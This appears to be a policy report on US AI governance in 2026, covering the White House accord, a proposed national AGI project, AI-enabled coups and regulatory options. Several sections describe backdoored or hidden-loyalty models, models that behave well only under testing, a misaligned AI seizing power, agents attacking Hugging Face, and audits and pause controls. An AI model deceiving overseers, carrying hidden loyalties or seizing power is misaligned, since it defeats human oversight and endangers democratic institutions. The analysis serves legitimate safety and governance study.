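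Some critics suspected that the government simply wanted to hurt Anthropic. Officials such as Michael had publicly attacked the company during the Pentagon dispute, and David Sacks, who had recently been Trump's adviser on AI, had called it "woke". Ball said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or came from an extreme concern for national security. Commerce lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its safeguards and agreed to cooperate. This gives some support to the official explanation, because a government that only wanted to hurt the company could have kept the controls in place longer.

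### From orders to promises

The administration took a softer approach in the autumn. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised risk assessments, outside reviews and internal checks on how their models behave. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force.

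The accord's name is misleading because it covers today's AI as well as anything that might exceed human abilities. Trump signed an order on the same day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

On October 4, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to advise Trump on the risks of AI and the government's role in dealing with them, so its report would be due in mid-February 2027 if the 120 days began when it adopted the charter.

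The charter covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The charter also proposes studying whether the law should require labs to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has asked the president's science advisers to examine three risk areas: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. It has already told labs to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

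Clayton compares his approach to finance, where regulators and banks worked out ways of measuring risk together. The comparison is useful up to a point, but financial regulators can cooperate with banks partly because the banks know the regulators can also inspect and fine them. Nothing published by early October gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. House Democrat Lori Trahan similarly said the plan lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and her fellow House Democrat Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would offer real protection or only good publicity.

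Some of the officials who fought Anthropic now help advise on rules for the whole industry. Michael is one of the task force's three vice chairs, Hegseth is a member, and Sacks takes part from outside government. They know the subject, and the Pentagon has a legitimate interest in it. But Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether the task force will treat its incident reports the same way as a competitor's.

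### Deadlines without penalties

On December 3, officials met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates for the promises in the accord. The table combines the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) with details from The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

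| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| December 31, 2026 | Draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum standards for its internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance |

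The dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can at least ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies say only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting on time, and The News International notes that the accord doesn't make clear what happens to a company that fails to comply. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who may hesitate to criticise a client. The accord would be more convincing if the government chose the auditors or published their findings.

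The officials and companies also said that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, which keeps payments and private messages secure. They were responding to concern about an AI breakthrough that might weaken older encryption methods. The government can give such reassurance only if it knows what the labs have found, and for now it relies largely on the labs to tell it.

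The administration can pressure companies that break their promises, even though the accord contains no penalties. Lutnick's June 30 letter allows him to restore the controls on Anthropic's models, and Commerce could send a similar letter to any other lab. The companies would have no published rule specifying which failures might lead to one.

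## Would one government project be safer than several companies?

A government project would concentrate AGI development in one programme under direct government authority. This would go well beyond Washington's actions in 2026, when it blocked or pressured individual labs but left them to compete. A single American project would end the race between American labs and would probably be harder to steal from than today's labs. It would also alarm China and might be politically difficult to stop. The most careful comparison so far leans slightly against a single project, but acknowledges that it could easily be wrong.

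### What the project would consist of

The most detailed plan is in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, published in April 2025. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence officers, data-centre builders and former special forces soldiers. Most are anonymous, and the public copy has many redactions, so readers have to take a lot on trust. The Harrises also assume that China is already racing for superintelligence, which is doubtful. Their evidence on physical security is more direct, because they toured a large AI data centre with some of the former soldiers.

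They would put the Department of Energy in charge because it has experience with supercomputers, energy and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a project day to day. So the labs' own researchers would build the models in a public-private partnership, while the department supervised and closely monitored security and the control of the AI.

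The labs might merge or become contractors. To keep private money coming in, the project could sell the models it considered safe to sell and share the profits with the labs' investors. Taxpayers would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI. The Harrises doubt that the government could pay for everything. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget.

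The computers would need new buildings. According to the Harrises, several teams have studied whether an existing data centre could be made secure enough against a hostile state, and have tentatively concluded that it couldn't. New sites would be far from cities, with the servers set back from the walls so that nobody outside could read their electromagnetic signals. If this is right, the government couldn't simply take over the labs' current data centres. It would have to move the chips or buy new ones, and in the meantime the project would have either weak security or little computing power.

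The government could try to stop anyone else in the United States from training a rival model by buying up the necessary computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that it might use the Defense Production Act to make companies serve the project first. If that left too few chips for anyone else to train a frontier model, it would effectively ban rival models without nationalization. She notes that the legal and practical case for this is disputed. Buying up computing power would also do nothing about labs abroad, which the Harrises would slow down by other means, including sabotage.

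### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance about how to make a government AGI project less dangerous. She proposes seven features, all of which allow for the possibility that the project's leaders discover they can't control what they are building. She takes no position on whether the government should start such a project.

The first is a reporting system. Technical staff would report test results at regular intervals, each time the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president and the project's leaders. She bases the design on CRITIC, a government alert system set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees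 who thought their managers were ignoring a danger could anonymously have a representative argue their case.

The second feature she proposes is a set of rules for pausing development. Any technician could halt a training run by contacting a senior colleague on duty, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. The colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A spy could misuse this power to delay the project, so a pause of more than about an hour would need approval from more senior staff. The president could also order a halt. Even without an alarm, developers would have to stop at four checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to new systems or data. At each one they would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the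 next step is safe.

A board of civilians with technical expertise would decide whether to accept that argument, and continuing would require more than a bare majority. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the appointments on those of the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. That board can only make recommendations, but Congress would give hers the legal power to forbid a training run.

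The other four features would give the board and the president better information and more options:

- **Audit and risk monitoring.** An inspector would check whether the project followed its own rules. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, and would have no part in deciding whether the risk was worth taking.
- **Foreign intelligence.** An office independent of the developers would track China's progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights, a threat of war, or an attempted coup inside the project.
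- **Verification.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty, including controls built into chips.
- **Limits on automated research.** If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. The project would therefore set a maximum speed-up.

These rules would greatly slow the project if its leaders followed them. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so the board would have to keep refusing permission until somebody could. She accepts that delay, but a president who started the project to beat China might not, and he would nominate the board.

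Most of these features, including inspectors, checkpoints and a protected way to dissent, would also work at private companies, and Congress could require them. A single project would have the added freedom to stop without another American lab overtaking it.

### Would it end the race?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) looks at this question most closely. Tom Davidson did the original thinking, and Rose Hadshar helped develop the ideas and write the paper, which they call a rough research note.

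A single project would remove the domestic competition that makes labs cut corners in the race model. It would also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence. The chance that at least one does is about 23%, so a single project would be safer unless its own risk were more than four times that of a typical lab. But labs use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. If they would all succeed or fail together, the chance with five labs is still 5%, and merging them would not reduce it.

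Forethought points out that regulation could also reduce the pressure to cut corners, and that teams inside one project might still compete. Competition sometimes improves safety too. Labs look for flaws in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and can win customers by being more reliable. A monopoly would have less reason to do any of this.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three and a half times OpenAI's capacity and about three times all of China's. A merged project could use this advantage to extend its lead and then slow down for safety. But much of that capacity serves customers, who would lose service if the project used it all for research. Merging would also add this capacity only once. OpenAI alone would reach 6.1 million in about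 15 months if its capacity grew 2.7-fold a year, the rate for private AI supercomputers.

Everyone the Harrises asked agreed that China would notice the project because it would use too much energy to hide. They expected China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project. Forethought adds that China might merge its labs too, perhaps more efficiently than the US, or blockade Taiwan.

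China seems more likely to respond to an American project with sabotage, theft or pressure on Taiwan than to succeed with a rushed project of its own, because merging its labs would not give them more chips. But an American project might also persuade the Chinese government, which has so far prioritized the wide use of AI, to start racing for superintelligence.

### Would it protect the weights?

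If several labs have similar models, a thief only needs to breach the least careful one. A single government project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies in reaching SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels.

The Harrises show how far away that is. A former special forces soldier estimated that a roughly $20,000 attack could disable a key part of the $2 billion data centre they toured. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. The Harrises also found that one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. Anyone who tampered with those chips could get into the servers.

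Sabotage can also lead to theft. If an attack destroyed the project's secure site, its leaders would have to stop work or move the model to a less secure site, where it would be easier to steal.

Forethought replies that a single project would be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start earlier. A very large project might even have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs did. Better security would therefore do more to stop criminals and weaker states from stealing the weights than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive.

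Many security improvements don't require merging the companies into one project. The Harrises say that protecting a site against the $20,000 attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which any frontier lab or cloud company could afford. The government could require that protection at every site.

More worryingly, the Harrises' plan calls for offensive operations against China's AI projects from the beginning, because they say defences alone can't protect a superintelligence project. They admit this risks escalation but think doing nothing is riskier. Attacking Chinese labs would give China a reason to attack the project in return, and the project would lose some of the security gained by merging the labs.

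### Would its leaders stop in time?

Five competing labs can pause together only if they all agree or the government makes them. A single project could stop on one person's order, without losing customers to a rival. The Harrises also report that many lab employees don't expect their bosses to act on signs that a model is deceiving them, especially under pressure to release it.

But a government project would face its own pressures. Forethought warns that if leaders justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause at the critical moment, even with a larger lead. Military planners would be counting on the results, and officials who proposed a delay would have to explain why they were willing to let China catch up.

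The power to stop is useful only if whoever has it is willing to use it. OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown two months later. If his administration had been running the only project that summer, it is far from clear that it would have paused longer than OpenAI did.

### Who would notice its mistakes?

A single project could bring together researchers who now keep their safety findings from each other as trade secrets. It could also give officials direct access to those researchers. The Harrises heard from dozens of people, in government and at the labs, that company policy teams filter what officials learn.

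A secret project would lose some of this expertise. The Harrises say a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, and they treat this as a security problem. A project that excluded them might be harder to spy on, but it would lack some of the people who best understand how the models work. Other researchers might refuse to move to a remote site or accept constant monitoring.

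A government project would also be harder for outsiders to examine. Academics and independent testers can now examine released models, and companies examine each other's. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards in June. If the government classified its models, only people with permission could look for such flaws, and they might not be free to publish them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes recruiting board members from independent safety organisations, but she admits that few people have the right expertise and that experts disagree widely about the risks.

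AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes almost the opposite. Its plan would make all AI research public, let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Publishing the research would let more people check it but also copy it, so the plan depends on an international agreement to slow everyone down.

### How good is the Manhattan Project comparison?

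Supporters of a government project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The comparison is sometimes very loose. In October, Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* likened Trump's Super Intelligence Force to the Manhattan Project, although the task force only gives advice.

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb programme in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, or around $30 billion in today's money, and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, not on designing the weapon. Private contractors did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

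Like the Manhattan Project, a government AI project would spend most of its money on infrastructure and rely on contractors, but its contractors would want far more than the one-dollar fee above costs that DuPont accepted. The cloud companies' expected spending in 2025 was about ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* notes that the US government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. With AI, the government would be taking over an industry that private investors had already built.

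The project's speed is a poor guide too, because the bomb's designers had a definite goal and a single explosion proved they had reached it. No such test exists for whether people can control a superintelligence, since a capable model might behave well only during testing.

The record on espionage is more relevant. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass passed secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, and Fuchs didn't confess until 1950. Soviet intelligence knew about the project well before Vice President Harry Truman, who learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945.

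A similar leak from an AI project could do damage much faster. After the war, the Soviets still needed four years to produce plutonium and build a bomb. A country that stole model weights could run them immediately in data centres it already had.

The project also outlived its original purpose. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos soon afterwards for reasons of conscience, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the United States used the bombs against Japan in August, although some of the scientists had appealed to the government not to. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the committee advising the president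 on the bomb consulted a panel of four physicists, who were not full members and whose advice wasn't binding.

A government AI project could easily continue after the original reason for it had gone. If the government built one out of fear of China and then learned that China wasn't close, it would still have the data centres, the contracts and thousands of employees who believed in the work. Private labs are also hard to stop, since their investors want a return. But a government can also classify the evidence that its original reason has gone, and then voters wouldn't know there was anything to reconsider.

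### What Forethought concludes

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought find it "very unclear" whether a single project would be better or worse than several, but their best guess is that it would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one place. They don't expect it to do much to prevent AI from escaping human control or to help the United States finish first, because they think China would respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the model weights.

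They say they could be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, if China lacks the chips to speed up, or if someone designs a project with robust limits on its power, though they haven't seen such a design. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher and expects regulation to fail has a better reason to want one project.

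Hadshar and Davidson thought the US government could restrain competing labs and would be willing to secure them. Regulation now looks less likely, since by December 2026 the government had relied mostly on a voluntary accord without penalties. This weakens the case for several labs, but it does little to strengthen the case for a government project, which the same officials would have to design and run. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

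They also reject the argument that a single project is inevitable, so people should start designing it now. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, there is room for at least two. They largely agree with the Harrises on security, and both groups want much better protection for frontier AI whether or not the government starts its own project.

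## Could state control end in a seizure of power at home?

State control could end in a seizure of power at home if AI took over enough of the work of soldiers and officials and answered to one person. A head of government could seize power more easily under state control, because the best AI and the army would be under the same command. A company chief would find it harder, as long as inspectors could see what the company was building. Safeguards could reduce both dangers, but those that exist today are weak or partial.

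### Why coups have needed so many people

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that one could happen even in an established democracy.

Seizing power, like holding it, has so far required soldiers and officials to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had entered the chamber and voted unanimously to end it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. If machines that simply obeyed had been sent instead, they might have sealed the building before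 the lawmakers could vote.

Replacing people with AI that always obeys could make a coup easier. As a rough illustration, suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each is 90% likely to do so, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If AI takes over 15 of the posts, only five people still have to obey, and the chance rises to 0.9 to the power of 5, or about 59%.

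Human commanders watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and a coup can succeed just because everyone expects it to. But they are still different people, and some may refuse an order that others obey. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all obey or all refuse, depending on how its developer had trained it.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would make such a coup more likely. One is AI that is openly loyal to particular leaders, meaning it carries out their orders whatever the law says. Suppose a government legally replaces retiring officers and civil servants with AI systems that take orders through the normal chain of command, with the president at the top. Then the president loses an election, claims fraud and orders the systems to keep his successor out of office. The systems comply,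 and too few people are left in the chain of command to stop him by refusing.

AI could also have hidden loyalties. Cotra gives the example of a government that unknowingly relies on AI loyal to a company's chief executive. Government testers might find nothing wrong with the AI, and the executive might wait years before using his advantage. Meanwhile, the loyalty could spread, because a few compromised systems could be the basis for a whole AI workforce.

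Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to seize power, especially if they have already replaced their employees with AI loyal to themselves. Officials or a foreign government could also do so. Amadori and colleagues add that one engineer or a cyberattack might be enough to plant a back door in a superintelligence. They warn of "snap coups", because whoever controlled such a system could subvert any political or military authority.

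The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Suppose a president's advisers have AI that is far better at law and political strategy than anything the opposition can use. They use it to find gaps in the constitution, draft emergency decrees and write propaganda to defend them. Each step is arguably legal, and the government takes new ones faster than courts can rule on them, so the seizure of power may never look like a coup.

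Exclusive access will probably become dangerous first, because it requires the least AI capability. Models already help with legal research and persuasion, but no army could yet replace its infantry with robots.

*AI-Enabled Coups* opens with a fictional example that combines all three factors. In 2030 the US government sets up a single AI project. Its director replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only him, has it build hidden loyalties into the military's systems, and then turns those systems against the president. The threat in this example comes from the project's director, not from an elected leader or a company chief, so a state project would have to guard against its own managers as well as the politicians above them.

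A reader's comment on LessWrong's page for *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control at the same time. A misaligned system, whose real goals differ from its users', could then take power for itself. This risk should discourage a careful plotter, but someone about to lose office might take it.

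### A president, a company chief, or both

A head of government who controlled a state project would rely mostly on AI that was openly loyal to him. The armed forces already answer to him, so military AI that obeyed its commander would obey him without any tampering. Hidden loyalties would be useful mainly if he wanted the systems to keep obeying him after he left office. He would also have exclusive access to the best AI if the project had absorbed the rival labs, because courts and the opposition could not get AI as good elsewhere. Judges could still rule against him and legislators could cut off his funds, but both would depend on other people to carry out their decisions.

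A company chief would need AI with hidden loyalties to gain control of an army, because no defence ministry would knowingly buy weapons that took orders from him. Inside the company, openly loyal AI could replace the researchers who might otherwise notice his plan and object. He would have exclusive access to any model the company hadn't yet released, and with a large enough lead the company might be able to overpower the state. Courts and legislators might have the legal power to stop him but might not find out in time.

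If officials and executives worked together to seize power, the officials could provide lawful command of the armed forces and excuse the lab from inspections, and the executives could provide a version of the model without its usual limits. Hidden loyalties would be easier to install in the model if the people responsible for finding them were part of the plan. Partnerships between governments and companies can already weaken legal limits on surveillance. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) notes that private companies build many of the systems that governments and police departments use, and that privatization can legitimise surveillance that would be considered extra-legal if the state ran it.

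| Who seizes power | How state control raises the risk | How it lowers the risk | Which check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government with a state project | The best AI and the army have the same commander, and there may be no rival lab | Better security makes tampering by outsiders harder | Staff who refuse, because AI has replaced them, and then courts and the legislature, which can't enforce their decisions |
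| Company chief with a private lab | The state may come to depend on a single supplier | Inspectors can look for hidden loyalties, and officials can shut the lab down | Courts and the legislature, which find out too late, and rival labs if they are far behind |
| Officials and executives together | Two groups that could have watched each other join one programme | Only if courts and legislators can inspect the programme themselves | Rival labs, which the programme has absorbed, and the legislature, which gets its information from the plotters |

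The first two rows differ because a government can inspect a company and arrest its chief executive, but nobody can do the same to a government. A state project therefore needs checks that its own leaders can't switch off. The public-private partnership that the Harrises recommend would need these checks even more, because its officials and executives would be working together from the start.

### The narrow corridor

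A free country needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to resist that state. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson called the space between too much state power and too little "the narrow corridor" in their 2019 book of that name. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) charts Britain from 1789 to 2020, with civil society's power on the horizontal axis and state power on the vertical one. A strong state with a weak society, at the top left, is a "despotic Leviathan". A state too weak to keep order or protect rights, at the bottom, is an "absent Leviathan". The corridor runs diagonally between them, and a country stays in it only if state and society grow stronger together.

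Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this idea to AGI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They stress that free institutions don't maintain themselves. The state and society both keep trying to gain power, the right balance differs from one country to another, and new technology can upset it. In *Future-proofing governance in the age of AGI*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bullock compares democracies to highwire walkers and new technology to gusts of wind.

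AGI could push a country towards despotism by making people's behaviour much easier to monitor. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and for most of history they have had too few officials to measure much. AI could watch every camera continuously and enforce every rule. This would be harsh, because many laws assume that officials will use discretion. Tesla's self-driving software learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police usually ignore this when people do it, but in 2022 the US road safety regulator made Tesla recall the software. If AI applied every law to everyone this strictly, people could live under much harsher rules without any legislature having voted for them.

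Bullock and colleagues think centralized control may be the most important of these concerns. If AGI does the work of a government department, very few people will make the department's decisions unless others are deliberately given a say in how it runs. AI could also affect elections. Some researchers have suggested giving each citizen a "digital twin", an AI model of the person's views that could vote or comment on policy for them. A government that could manipulate the twins could control the votes and comments that are supposed to direct it.

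AGI could also make the state too weak. If it spread faster among private groups than in government, people could use it to create false identities and financial structures too complicated for officials to follow. There might also be too many AI agents for regulators to keep up with. So keeping AGI away from the state wouldn't be safe either. Bullock and colleagues think governments could use AGI to improve public services, and give American tax audits as an example. Simple automated checks have singled out poor families because their returns are easy for a computer to process. More capable AI could take people's circumstances into account and examine the complicated returns of the rich.

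Society's power could fall at the same time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments respond to citizens partly because they need their labour, taxes and military service, and that this pressure may matter even more than elections. Bullock and colleagues cite van Noort's related theory that factory employment helped to spread democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If AI does the work and the fighting, a government no longer has these reasons to listen. On the chart, the country then moves both up and to the left, the quickest way out of the corridor.

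### Would winning the race protect democracy?

Bullock and colleagues want democratic states to stay ahead of authoritarian ones, but their own analysis suggests that this wouldn't be enough. Winning would remove a foreign threat, but it would also greatly increase the government's power without strengthening the courts, the press or the voters. A democracy that won by merging its labs into a secret project would already have weakened some of those checks.

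A state project could make foreign domination less likely and still leave democracy less safe, if it makes a coup at home more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a state project there is a 10% chance that a foreign dictatorship comes to dominate the country, and a 2% chance of a successful coup at home if it doesn't. The chance that democracy survives both is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88%. If a state project halves the foreign danger to 5%, democracy is safer only if the chance of a coup stays below about 7%. If the project raises that chance to 10%, democracy's chance of surviving falls to 85.5%. Anyone who supports a state project to protect democracy therefore needs an estimate of both dangers.

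Supporters of state control can point out that a democracy has had a monopoly on an overwhelming weapon before. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it held elections as usual. In 1948, President Truman even refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, leaving them with a civilian commission. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, lasting four years. Atomic bombs are also useless for most of what a dictator needs to do at home, such as reading people's letters, arresting opponents and running ministries, all of which AI could help with.

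Surveillance is a better comparison, and democracies' record there is worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* quotes the researcher Steven Feldstein, who says that even democracies with a strong rule of law often fail to protect people's rights in their surveillance programmes. From 1956 to 1971, for example, the FBI ran a secret programme that spied on and disrupted civil rights groups and other political organisations. It ended after activists broke into an FBI office and gave the files they found to newspapers. American democracy survived, and Congress later investigated. But the public learned about the programme because the office kept paper files that a few people could carry away, and a well-guarded AI system might leave much less to find.

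Another reply is that concentrated private power may be harder to check. Voters can't remove a chief executive, the Constitution mostly restrains the government rather than companies, and freedom-of-information laws don't reach a lab's internal documents. These are good reasons for the state to inspect labs and limit what they do, but they don't show that it should take them over, because the usual ways of removing a president work only while enough officials and soldiers respect the result.

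### Could safeguards be built in?

Davidson and his co-authors accept that governments will use advanced AI and propose ways to make it harder to abuse. These include training models to obey the law over any leader, auditing them for hidden loyalties, sharing access to the strongest systems, and setting rules for government and military use.

Training models to refuse illegal orders would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials provide now. Such training already exists in part. Under Anthropic's January 2026 principles for Claude, the model should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The principles cover the company's general-access models, but Anthropic says that some specialised models fall outside them. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibit mass surveillance and uses that erode participation in civic life. Neither company's rules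 would bind a government that trained its own model.

A model trained to put the law first would still have to judge whether an order is legal. A president who orders troops into the capital will usually have a lawyer who says the order is legal, and a court might take weeks to rule otherwise. It would be safer to train models to refuse a few clearly defined actions, such as closing the legislature or ignoring a final court ruling, than to have them judge every order. Whoever controls the training could also remove these limits later, so a second institution would have to approve changes to military models. American law currently discourages such limits, since the D.C. Circuit accepted the ones Anthropic trained into its models as a reason to exclude the company.

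Audits for hidden loyalties are still experimental. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to behave well until they saw a particular cue, and found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove the hidden behaviour. The following year, the company asked four teams to find a model's secret objective. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only question the model from outside and had no access to its training data. Auditors would therefore need to work inside a project, and its leaders could refuse them access on grounds of secrecy. Auditors would also have to confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested.

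Even a good audit could miss a loyalty that a skilled team had worked hard to hide. Buying AI from several suppliers would limit the damage, but a single state project would rule that out. If each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of selling compromised systems, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1%, although the chance that at least one is rises from 10% with one supplier to 27%. Most governments should accept that trade-off, because one disloyal system among several is much less dangerous than an army that runs entirely on one.

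If courts, legislators and inspectors could use the same AI as the president, they could check his legal arguments and look for abuses as quickly as his staff could commit them. They could use it through a secure service, since giving them copies of the weights would make theft easier, and they wouldn't need its most dangerous abilities, such as hacking. But they don't command troops, so shared access would do more against gradual abuses than against a sudden coup.

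This kind of access exists only for ordinary commercial models. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for a dollar. No law gives Congress or the courts access to the models that labs use internally, and the testers at CAISI, who see some models before release, work for the president's administration. Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States and its allies build frontier AI in a joint project with companies, which would share control still more widely. He thinks such a project could be less prone to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state.

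Rules for military use are the most developed of these safeguards, but governments wrote most of them for other purposes. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. An 1878 American law makes it a crime to use the army to enforce domestic law without authorisation, but another law lets the president use the army this way in some emergencies. The prosecutors who would bring a case also work for the president. The European Union's AI Act, which is much stricter about civilian AI, exempts systems made only for military or national security purposes.

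New rules could require human approval before any military AI operates inside the country, and limit how many systems one person can command. Publishing the rules would help even if enforcement was weak, because officers, reporters and legislators would know what counted as a violation. But such rules work only if someone outside the chain of command can see how the systems are used and has the power to shut them down.

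## What lies between a private company and a state project?

Governments can gain power over AI labs without running them. They can claim a legal right to block dangerous models, take shares in the labs, let investors worldwide own them, or build AI jointly with other governments. The right to block models would probably do the most for safety with the least disruption, as long as officials had to justify each use. As of December 2026, the United States had no law granting this right, and no frontier lab operated fully under any of the other three arrangements.

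| Arrangement | Who owns the labs | Who decides what they build | Who can stop a model | In force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership with a public veto | Private shareholders | Each company, within legal limits | A government agency | Voluntary promises, and state laws that mostly require disclosure |
| Public equity | The state and private shareholders | Each company's board | The board, where the state may or may not have seats | A federal stake in Intel, but none in a frontier lab |
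| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Whoever holds the shares with the most votes | The government of the host country | Some labs or their parent companies have public shares, with no special protection from seizure |
| Joint control by several countries | The member governments, perhaps with companies | A council of members | Depends on the council's voting rules | Nothing |

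### A right to block models

In June 2026, Amodei made the most detailed proposal for a government veto, which would apply to his own company, Anthropic. He proposed regulating AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, which need the agency's approval before they can carry passengers. A government agency or an authorised private tester would check every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If a model was too dangerous, the government could block its release or reverse it. Officials could use this power only against those four dangers, and the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, the ideas went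 far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

Five months later, Amodei (2026) proposed stricter regulation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The government would also be able to stop a lab from training a frontier model or using it internally, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. This would close the main gap in the Commerce Department's June order, which didn't stop Anthropic from building its next models. Labs would have to assess the risks before each training run and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that federal law would set minimum requirements and states could be stricter.

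The most unusual part of Amodei's proposal is a waiting period. He wants Congress to bar labs from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). This would give people time to study the model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

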